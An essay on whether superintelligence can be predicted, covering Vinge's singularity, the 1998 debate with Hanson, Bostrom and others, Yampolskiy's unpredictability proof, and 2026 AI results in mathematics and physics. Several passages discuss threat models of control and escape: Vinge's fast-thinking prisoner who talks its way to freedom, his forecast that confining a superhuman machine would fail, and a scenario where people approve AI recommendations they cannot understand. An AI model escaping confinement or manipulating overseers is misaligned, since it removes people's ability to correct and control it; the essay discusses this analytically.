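# Superintelligence and the limits of prediction: why analyses leave it out and what that costs them

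## What it means for experts to be unable to keep up with AI

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system as of late 2026. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, extended this argument in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought that writers who tried to extrapolate past that point were already finding that they could not know what would follow.

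Many analyses of the future of AI stop at roughly the point where experts can no longer keep up with it. They describe AI that does the work of a good professional, or a very good one, and go no further, on the grounds that nobody can say anything reliable about what comes next. Whether this follows depends on what "keeping up" means and how much we require of a prediction.

### Prediction, superintelligence and beyond-expert AI

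To predict is to assign unequal probabilities to possible futures. A forecaster who gives one candidate in an election a 90 percent chance of winning has made a prediction, although the other candidate may still win. A forecaster with no information would have to split the chances evenly. Almost everything that people call prediction falls between that ignorance and the near-certainty that the sun will rise tomorrow.

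The economist Robin Hanson applied this definition in a mailing-list debate. Another participant had claimed that if superhuman intelligence arrives before 2098, a forecast about 2098 made in 1998 would be essentially no better than one made in 1898. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) replied that a forecaster can do better by putting a higher probability on whatever turns out to be true, without ruling anything out. An ancestor in 1898 could have guessed at the number of their descendants in 2098, and at those descendants' body mass, age at death and most common religion. A modern forecaster, having realised how many things could happen, would spread the probabilities for several of these more widely. The wider spread is an improvement if the truth lies somewhere that the ancestor thought impossible. Hanson's argument distinguishes predicting badly from being unable to predict at all,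 but it assumes a rational forecaster and sets a low bar, since a forecast can beat one from 1898 and still be too vague to plan by.

An AI is beyond-expert, a lower bar than superintelligence, if it exceeds the best human experts in a stated field, whether or not it does so in all fields. Chess programs have met this bar for more than two decades, though they can do nothing else. People have lived with beyond-expert AI long enough to report what it is like, whereas superintelligence is still in the future. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment theory, defines superintelligence more strictly, as outperforming all humans on every cognitive problem. The looser "nearly every" suits forecasting better, because a system could transform the world while still losing to people at a few tasks.

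### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two meanings of "greater than human." One, weak superhumanity, is a mind like a human one, run faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner in a locked house who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Each second for the jailers gives the prisoner more than eleven days to think. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

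Strong superhumanity means a better kind of mind, not just a faster one, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. The argument for the distinction is that a dog's mind, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years, would probably not reach any human insight.

A weakly superhuman system reaches its conclusions sooner than people do, but a person could have taken each step, so an expert with enough time could follow its reasoning. A strongly superhuman system might take steps that no person could. Vinge complained that many people who speculate about superintelligence assume the weak kind without saying so. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

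### Four ways of falling behind

An expert may be unable to foresee what an AI system will do, follow its work as it happens, check the result, or understand the result even after a good explanation. In mathematics and physics in 2026, these failures did not all occur together, though one might expect them to.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The AI developer OpenAI announced an answer on 8 September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a language model that could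 run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages) found a blowup some 88 hours after the first agents started work. In this blowup, the fluid begins at rest, under a smooth outside force, and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its speed grows without limit.

Few people could have foreseen this. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba said, "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes." Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and this surprised even OpenAI's own staff, who knew the system best. For Navier–Stokes, the staff did not commit to one answer but set some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove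 that it need not.

Still, experts could predict part of what happened. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build singularities by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. The remaining task was to do this while keeping the outside force smooth, so specialists in that approach knew what the missing piece had to accomplish but not what it would look like. After the Euler result, OpenAI's staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the open problems and moved agents onto it from the others. Their prediction about the system was correct, although they could not have written its proof in advance.

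No one could have followed the work as it happened. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the proof, more than eight every second, and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 700 years without sleep to read it all. OpenAI's staff did influence the search, but they relied on summaries written by an AI. After some time, they had Codex, the company's coding agent, gather the most useful insights from each group of agents, and they passed these on to other groups.

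Much of this resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity, with many agents in place of a faster clock speed. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours amounts to about a century of machine time. The number of agents is probably not the whole explanation, though. The Euler result took at most 5,000 agent-hours, or two to three working years for one person, and mathematicians had spent far longer on the problem. The comparison is rough because an agent writes much faster than a person.

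People can know a good deal about a process they cannot follow. The physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) noted in *Re: The Singularity* that if quantum computers are as efficient as physicists presume, no ordinary computer that fits in our universe could simulate even a modest one. He did not think this was the sense of "incomprehensible" that matters for the claim that people can see nothing past superhuman intelligence. A physicist who cannot trace a quantum computer's states can still say which algorithm it is running, and if it factors a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

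The Navier–Stokes proof could be checked in much the same way. After the agents finished, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every inference. A mathematician who trusts Lean therefore doesn't need to trust the agents. As Quanta Magazine explains, people must still confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. That is far less work than checking the argument. People who could not have foreseen the proof, and did not see it being produced, can therefore establish that it is correct.

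Experts can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI developer, had spent about a year on the same family of problems with the help of AI models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations. A week later they had a proof that Lean had verified. But Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised for releasing one of their three papers in a state that could "only be described as AI slop". They had planned a more elegant version but ran out of time when word of their progress leaked.

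A patient mathematician can repair bad exposition, but a deeper failure is conceivable. Arbital uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people cannot search all of a system's options in some field, so the system can do things they did not think of. Noughts and crosses is too small for this, because people can work through every game. In the strong form, people also do not know all the rules of the field, and they might fail to recognise a solution even if someone told them about it beforehand. The standard example is a person in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Nothing about Navier–Stokes was like that, since OpenAI could describe the vortex in a paragraph when the proof appeared, and the intellectual debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was plain.

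AI's work is easier to check in mathematics than in most fields because Lean can verify proofs by computer. In physics, experts have begun to fall behind in checking it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a definite answer that was hard to guess and impossible to look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. The team gave the problems to five AI agents without hints and graded their final answers against the experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under three dollars each.

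Astra's score first looked lower because the team thought it had made mistakes in several other problems. The team then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions to those problems. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. The only problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would generate a given curve, which no other agent solved either.

The experts' check failed at first, then recovered because they could still redo the calculation and a conflicting answer gave them a reason to try. If an expert and an agent had made the same error, no one would have noticed it.

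Older tests had the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) contains an audit of 230 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions that experts wrote to measure AI. Of the 98 that the audit rejected, the auditors attributed 86 to errors in the test, 4 to errors by the grader and 8 to errors by the model. Without the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 to 79 percent. In a second test, on condensed matter physics, the auditors found errors in 30 of 50 questions, and the same model's score rose from 61 to 87 percent after corrections. Experts who cannot check an AI system's work may therefore underrate it, which is a less familiar danger than trusting it too much.

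Fields also differ in how much checking they allow. The glossary of the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines "verifiable domains" as fields in which a computer can objectively test whether an output is correct, such as coding, certain parts of mathematics, and games like chess. Developers can train AI more effectively in these fields because the system gets plenty of reliable feedback. AI therefore tends to overtake experts first where its work is easiest to check, so experts may find its work harder to check in later years than in 2026. Policy and strategy have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In "Take-Off", the most extreme of the office's five scenarios, AI systems from 2029 coordinate faster than people can directly oversee, and people approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. The office wrote the scenarios for testing policies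 and attaches no probability to any of them.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI is ahead of experts in some fields and behind them in others. The Government Office for Science calls progress "jagged", with great strength in one area next to persistent weakness in another. It cites the evaluation group METR, which measured how long a software task leading models can complete about half the time, and found that the length grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now match world experts at calculation, even in specialised areas. The agents also have a broader range than any individual, and the team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of its 50 problems.

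The same physicists found the agents weaker at the earlier stages of research. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and the agents were not good at this. When the team asked for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person might find dull. Chandra and colleagues describe this as an impression from their own work that they could not quantify, and they do not claim that these weaknesses will last. The Navier–Stokes effort had a similar division of labour. The agents found the proof, while people drew up the list of problems and decided where to send more agents.

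Mathematicians and physicists can no longer foresee or follow some of the work that AI does in their fields, but they still have a good deal to say about it. An analyst who leaves out superintelligence because experts will not be able to keep up with it therefore needs to specify which of four failures, if any, justifies the omission: people may be unable to foresee what such a system will do, follow it, check it, or understand it.

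## The claim that nothing can be foreseen past superhuman intelligence

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", an early story by Vernor Vinge about a chimpanzee with human intelligence. Vinge pitched the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell Jr., a sequel about a human with amplified intelligence. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with the risks of new technology, Campbell replied, "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

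Campbell apparently reasoned that nobody knows what it is like to be superintelligent, so nobody can describe it. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls this silly, because Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and stories about atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison is not quite fair to Campbell. An author can describe a rocket from the outside, but a story about a brilliant character must eventually include a brilliant idea, which the author has to think of first. Analysts have an easier job than novelists here, because they can study what superintelligence would do to wages or wars without knowing how it feels to be superintelligent.

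### The wall across the future

Vinge turned this problem of storytelling into a claim about history. He later recalled that the phrase "technological singularity" came to him on a panel in 1982. He thought that very soon after people built a mind equal to a human one, things would be very different and "in some sense unknowable", because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes this recollection and a short piece Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls that piece his first "fling" at the subject in print. In it, he called the coming change impenetrable and compared it to the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. He added that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between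 for the world to remain intelligible.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge presented the experience of "hard" science fiction writers as evidence. These writers try to work out in detail what technology might do, and they had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Even a civilisation spread over a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

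Vinge still wrote novels. In an interview with the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he described two ways around the difficulty. An author can invent a disaster that sets technology back, or divide the galaxy into zones that limit how far progress can go, as Vinge did in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Both keep superintelligence out of the part of the story that readers have to follow.

### The argument in four steps

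Vinge did not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Minds more intelligent than ours will appear, and they will then drive progress in place of people.
2. They will differ from us about as much as we differ from other animals.
3. A lesser mind cannot understand a much greater one.
4. Our models of the world, which we built from human history, will therefore fail.

Vinge argued for the opening step by comparing how fast animals, people and machines can solve problems. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a new design only by letting it live or die. People can ask "what if?" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation faster still would speed things up again. Decades earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching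 an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge read him as meaning ordinary progress that had become very fast, and thought the change he himself described was different in kind because something other than a human being would be doing the inventing.

The middle steps have much less support. An argument about the speed of simulation supports the conclusion that a superhuman mind would reach its results sooner, but not that people would be unable to understand them. To support the claim that they would be unable to, Vinge relied on comparisons with animals. He wrote that a machine of the kind I. J. Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and named the rise of humankind.

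The conclusion also has a strong and a weak version, and Vinge moved between them. Strong unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know anything useful in advance about a world shaped by superintelligence. Weak unpredictability is the claim that people can foresee such a world less well, and in less detail, than they could foresee past change. The "opaque wall" suggests the strong claim, and Vinge made it outright in a 1995 *Wired* interview, now in Elon University's archive of predictions, when he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". His statement in the 1993 essay that "our old models must be discarded" is compatible with the weak claim, since scientists have often discarded a model and found that its replacement predicted more.

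### What Vinge was willing to predict

A prediction horizon is the point past which a forecaster claims nothing useful can be said. Vinge placed his after the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He was unusually definite about the arrival itself, giving a period of 2005 to 2030, which has four years left. He based this period on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he listed signs that the arrival was getting closer. Automation would replace jobs at higher and higher levels, and new ideas would spread faster. He estimated that in the 1960s new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months.

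He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up".

If Vinge's argument works, it justifies declining to predict what happens after superintelligence arrives, but not declining to estimate when it will arrive or whether it will arrive at all.

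Vinge himself made predictions about the world after superhuman intelligence. He predicted that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail, and he thought human extinction was possible. He expected that there would still be work for machines of merely human ability, some of it inside larger minds. He also expected the strongest minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Some of these forecasts may be wrong, but someone who consistently held the strong claim of unpredictability could not have made them. They make sense if Vinge believed the weak claim and sometimes worded it as the strong one.

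### The exchange of 1998

Five years after the essay, Robin Hanson organised a public examination of the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they seldom examined any one point. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not take part. Thirteen people, including Hanson, commented. Vinge replied to each, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

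Vinge wrote in his replies that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. The critics he was answering mostly accepted that this was possible, but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the singularity into three claims. "Verticality" is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that its graph turns almost straight up. "Superintelligence" is the claim that people will create minds greater than their own. "Unpredictability" is the claim that nobody can know what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom pointed out that a person could accept any of them without the others. He was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two were true.

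Verticality changes only the date of a forecast. If AI packs a century of medical research into five years, a forecaster who expected a cure for some disease within the century should now expect it within five years. Very fast change does make forecasting harder in practice, since people have less time to notice and correct mistakes, but this is a reason only for weak unpredictability.

Superintelligence does not imply Unpredictability either, unless one also assumes the disputed claim that lesser minds cannot understand greater ones. It may not even imply Verticality. Max More, another of the thirteen, expected a "Surge" rather than a singularity. He argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with companies and people who move slowly. If More was right, people would have time to study superintelligence and revise their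 forecasts as its effects unfolded.

Bostrom also pointed out that Unpredictability rules out knowledge of the world after superintelligence by any method, which is a stronger claim than that people know little about it. One reliable forecast would therefore refute it. (Bostrom and Michael Nielsen each offered some, based on goals, economic competition and the laws of physics.) A year before the exchange, Bostrom had made a related argument to a list member who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. On that definition, whether a singularity occurs depends partly on who is forecasting. If Bostrom found a way to make some meaningful prediction, no singularity would occur for him, even if machines all around him were improving at tremendous speed.

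Bostrom did grant that, in one respect, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. A person might know what a future world will contain and still have no feeling for what it would be like to live there. That was Campbell's difficulty with Vinge's story. A good deal of useful prediction is still possible without that feeling.

### Goldfish, insects and general intelligence

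Outside the 1993 essay, Vinge had compared people faced with posthumans to goldfish faced with people, "permanently clueless" about the world around them. Hanson objected that the comparison assumes a ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand anything much higher than itself. He thought the sciences of mind do not support this assumption. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express only a narrow range of things and general systems, which can express almost anything and can eventually compute a huge range of results. Hanson argued that humans became general systems when they acquired language, and that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding.

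On this account, whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. People can think abstractly, and they have psychology, neuroscience and computer science to draw on. Hanson allowed that the most competitive future minds might require concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to doubt that people could develop those concepts or learn them from an explanation. He also thought the comparison should be with humanity rather than with an individual, since groups already understand things that no single member does.

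He also observed that Vinge had concluded future minds would be strange by applying present-day ideas about minds, such as what would happen if they could be copied or joined. If those ideas are good enough to show that posthumans will be very different from us, then we already know something about posthumans.

Hanson's reply answers the goldfish comparison well, but it less clearly rules out a further line above the one that language crossed, which people could imagine no better than a goldfish can imagine grammar. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, tried to rule out such a line with an argument from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right instructions and enough memory and time. An old desktop machine is much slower than a new one, but in principle it can solve all the same problems. Sullivan suggested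 that people, or at least many of them, can act as universal computers too. The gap between a person and a superintelligence would then resemble the gap between two generations of computer chip. A difference in kind would have to resemble the gap between any computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan thought the existence of such a gap above us was "purely a matter of belief".

Sullivan applied the same reasoning to numbers. Dogs probably have a rough built-in sense of quantity that they cannot go beyond. People have a similar sense but have gone beyond it, to infinite numbers that no brain contains in advance. A superintelligence might find our hardest theorems obvious because they were built into it, but he did not consider that especially profound.

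The argument has two weaknesses. The first concerns the word "understand". A person with a pencil, enough paper and a list of rules could in theory work through every step that a superintelligent program takes and still have no idea what the program was about. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, mentions this possibility but sets it aside as trivial, because it would amount to using external storage to simulate another mind that understands. The second weakness is time. Sullivan conceded that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory can hold. One contributor to the Extropians list had compared detailed human understanding of a superintelligence to an early computer chip trying to break codes that a far faster chip generates and changes every day. The understanding might be obsolete when it came, "but it would still be understanding". That would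 not help a forecaster, who needs it beforehand.

In the list discussion, Hal Finney accepted the animal comparison and asked what follows from it. Insects don't understand human beings, but they probably don't understand anything, so Finney proposed basing the comparison on the model of the world that guides their behaviour. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have lived off human beings very successfully. These creatures predict us tolerably well in the respects their models cover, while missing nearly everything we think about. People might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about superintelligence without coming close to following its thoughts.

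However, Finney's examples are species that did well. The dodo had no fear of people because nothing in its past had given it a reason to fear them, so it was wrong about what it most needed to know, which was that people were dangerous. The animal comparison therefore allows for some prediction, but it does not assure us that the predictions will cover what matters most.

The events of 2026 also count against the comparison with goldfish. A goldfish cannot check a human's work, but people could check the result of the work behind the Navier–Stokes proof, even though they could neither foresee nor follow that work. The AI agents that found the proof may have been closer to weak superhumanity than to strong, so the case does not settle what would happen with a better kind of mind. It does show that a mind can fall far behind another in foresight and still be able to check its results.

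Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the exchange and later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought that much of the debate could not be resolved. He wrote that it came down either to how a specific AI would develop, which is an argument about real things, or to "battling analogies". He was probably right about the goldfish and butterflies, since each side could choose the animal that suited its case.

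### The tenth century and the air conditioner

Under strong cognitive uncontainability, people would not recognise a solution even if they saw it. The standard example asks how someone in the tenth century would have guessed that people in the twentieth, who had the same brains, would cool their houses. They might have suggested building somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room. They could not have foreseen air conditioning, which relies on the relation between pressure and temperature in a gas and on an electric motor to drive the compressor. According to the LessWrong page, someone who didn't know those facts would have had no reason to expect an air conditioner to work, even if they had somehow come up with the exact blueprint.

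Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* treats greater intelligence as the classic reason why people fail to anticipate an agent's options, but not the only one. A system that is less capable than a person overall can still surprise people if it searches among possibilities that humans handle badly, and most stories about programs doing unexpected things can be read this way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses "unpredictability", "unknowability" and "cognitive uncontainability" interchangeably, but surprises from less capable systems are a reason to keep the terms distinct.

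Whether people can contain an agent also depends on the field it acts in. Even noughts and crosses is safe only as long as the agent cannot affect the world outside the game. Human psychology is much more worrying because it is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the tricks people have found for influencing one another have often been surprising.

The argument for expecting strong uncontainability from superintelligence is inductive. Earlier generations did not know the physical laws their descendants' machines would depend on, and it would be odd if ours were the first to know all of them. But some fields are thoroughly known. Chemists have observed the rules of chemical reactions with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. There is weaker evidence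 that faster-than-light travel to new places is impossible, because such travel would make the absence of visitors from other civilisations even harder to explain.

The air conditioner example supports Vinge better than the goldfish example does, because it shows that a lack of knowledge alone can put a solution out of reach, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The person in the tenth century could not foresee the method, but with a few years of schooling they could have learned it and repaired the machine, which a chimpanzee could not do. The LessWrong page leaves open whether superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work. The person in the tenth century was also right that people in the twentieth century would want cooler houses and would find a way to have them.

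### How far Vinge retreated

Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge began his reply by conceding that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition was against it, but he admitted that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, particularly comparisons with distributed computer systems.

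He then restated the position he repeated throughout the exchange. Superhuman intelligence, he said, appears to be a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and if it exists, it will produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this mild form of the claim was still very credible. His intuition still favored the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him.

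Most of what goes on in a human head is not conscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. On the level-headed view, the same might be true of a superhuman. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, while its unconscious part coordinated vast amounts of information, so the superhuman would seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this "fairly imaginable". Sullivan remarked later in the discussion that something similar already exists. He had heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and he said the head of a large company makes decisions that rest on far more preparatory thought than one person could do.

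Vinge made another concession. He had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success. Nielsen gave examples of clearly stated goals that physics or the theory of computation appears to forbid, and Vinge accepted them. By then both men were discussing what superhuman minds could and could not achieve, which strong unpredictability would have ruled out.

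In a post of 7 September in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable". He thought most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years, we can hardly picture what they will become. In his view, Vinge's radical claim was that changes this large could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and that those machines were only decades away.

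This moved the dispute from Unpredictability to Verticality, where Hanson thought Vinge's argument was weak. He read it as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors that do the thinking, and objected that this doesn't fit the history of progress as economists usually measure it. Over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, progress accelerated greatly while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers became enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, because computers had so far been too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference but would come to dominate it within a few decades. Hanson agreed that computers could make some difference, but did not accept that it had to be as large as Vinge supposed.

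Near the end of the exchange, on 16 September, Vinge posted a ranking of possible futures, though he remarked that betting on them was foolish. First was a "very hard takeoff", an extremely quick passage to superhuman intelligence. Second was a future with no singularity, because engineers would never learn to manage complex software. He also repeated that his two sentences did not specify what the world would be like afterwards, and said he enjoyed speculating about it. Hanson answered, "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could now tell, Vinge used "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

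Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is a claim of weak unpredictability, although Vinge is the person others most often cite for the strong kind.

### The event horizon

Those citations are partly due to an image that many people connect with the wrong text. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* links the 1993 essay to a comparison with "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", past which posthuman intelligence would be as unknowable to us as our civilisation is to a goldfish. The essay mentions neither a black hole nor an event horizon. The black hole comes from Vinge's 1983 *Omni* piece, where he wrote about its centre, not its edge.

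An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light or other signal can escape, so someone outside can never observe what happens within, however good their instruments. The singularity at the centre is where the equations of general relativity stop giving sensible answers, and physicists hope that a better theory will give them. When Vinge explained his choice of the word "singularity" in 1998, he used it in this second sense, to mean that "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. He also said that a "wall" or "prediction horizon" was part of what he wanted to convey. But when a model fails, people can look for a better one, which would be pointless if the future lay behind an event horizon.

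Vinge's view came to be called the "event horizon" through Yudkowsky (2007), who sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and listed Vinge as the advocate of "Event Horizon". Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. This school's core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the resulting future will be far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is "absolutely unpredictable". He observed that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trends in computing to predict what the world will be like in 2099 cannot also hold that nothing is predictable once machines are smarter than people.

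LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* later turned the strong claim, including its black hole analogy, into a definition: once superintelligence arises, the result will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of other technologies are not. Both pages also give a reason that Vinge had not given in 1993, which is that a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. This argument does not depend on the goldfish analogy. Neither Hanson's point about language nor Sullivan's about computation refutes it, because it concerns what people can predict, not what they can understand once it is explained to them.

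## Predicting a smarter agent's actions and predicting its results

Vinge's principle holds that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since anyone who could would be as smart as the agent. In the usual illustration, a person who always knew where a chess champion would move could play as well as the champion by making the same moves. The principle grew out of Vinge's inability to write the sequel. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* gives Yudkowsky's rewording of that lesson, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, and Vinge's principle applies the same idea to real agents.

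Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to fields too complicated for perfect play and to predictions that people make "without machine aid". Without these limits, the claim has clear counterexamples.

### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof that leaves both limits out. It assumes the opposite of what he wants to establish and derives a contradiction:

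1. A superintelligence is a system smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
3. Anyone who can predict those decisions can make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. That person is then as smart as a system that is smarter than any person. This is impossible, so nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

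How much the proof rules out depends on what "accurately" means. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. One wrong prediction is enough to fail that standard, so the proof is compatible with a person predicting most of a superintelligence's actions, or giving better-than-chance probabilities for all of them. For example, even a beginner can predict a chess program's move when it has only one legal move.

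Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability limits how well statistical analysis can do but does not prevent it from doing better than chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) revisited the proof in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of dozens of such theorems. They classed it as not fully rigorous because it relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They also noted that it does not exclude imperfect predictions precise enough to be useful, and asked how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough. Most forecasters would ask the same thing, since people planning for a flood only need to know roughly how high the water will rise.

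The definition of superintelligence also limits the proof. If a superintelligence only has to exceed experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work, a person may equal it in a few kinds, and the proof doesn't apply to those.

### Time, copies and known best play

The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it, and that anyone who could have made it is as smart as the agent who did. Both assumptions fail in some ordinary cases.

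A person who has worked through every game of noughts and crosses knows the best play. No superintelligence could play better, and the person can predict its moves except where several are equally good. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) acknowledges that people can completely verify and explain a simple noughts-and-crosses program. This exception is narrow, because nobody knows perfect play in chess, let alone in business or war.

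A predictor may also have much more time than the agent. A reader of Arbital's page asked whether someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its exact moves. In principle they could. If a machine examines 100 million positions a second, a person examining one a second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its work. The reader therefore suspected that such a program is faster than people, not more intelligent. One could reply that intelligence includes reaching a good decision in time to use it. On either view, being able to reproduce the machine's decision eventually does not make a person as smart as the machine in the sense that matters during a game. The principle still holds if the prediction has to come before the move.

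Another way to predict a machine is to run a copy of it. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that an easy way to avoid humiliation by a chess program is to "run your own copy of the AI and do what it recommends." A person who does this should win about half the time. If the program contains no randomness and both copies have the same time and information, the person can also predict every move without becoming any better at chess.

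The simplest counterexample is an agent that truthfully announces its next decision. A child could predict it.

These exceptions are little help to a forecaster in 2026, who has no superintelligence to copy, slow down or question. For them, Vinge's principle holds in any complicated field. Guessing most of a superintelligence's actions would also be less reassuring than it sounds. In chess, a weaker player will predict the obvious recaptures but miss the game-deciding moves that only a stronger player would find.

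### Limits that apply to every program

Yampolskiy mentions two well-known limits on predicting computer programs, Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility. Both are often relevant to AI safety, but neither depends on how intelligent a program is.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the word "yes". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

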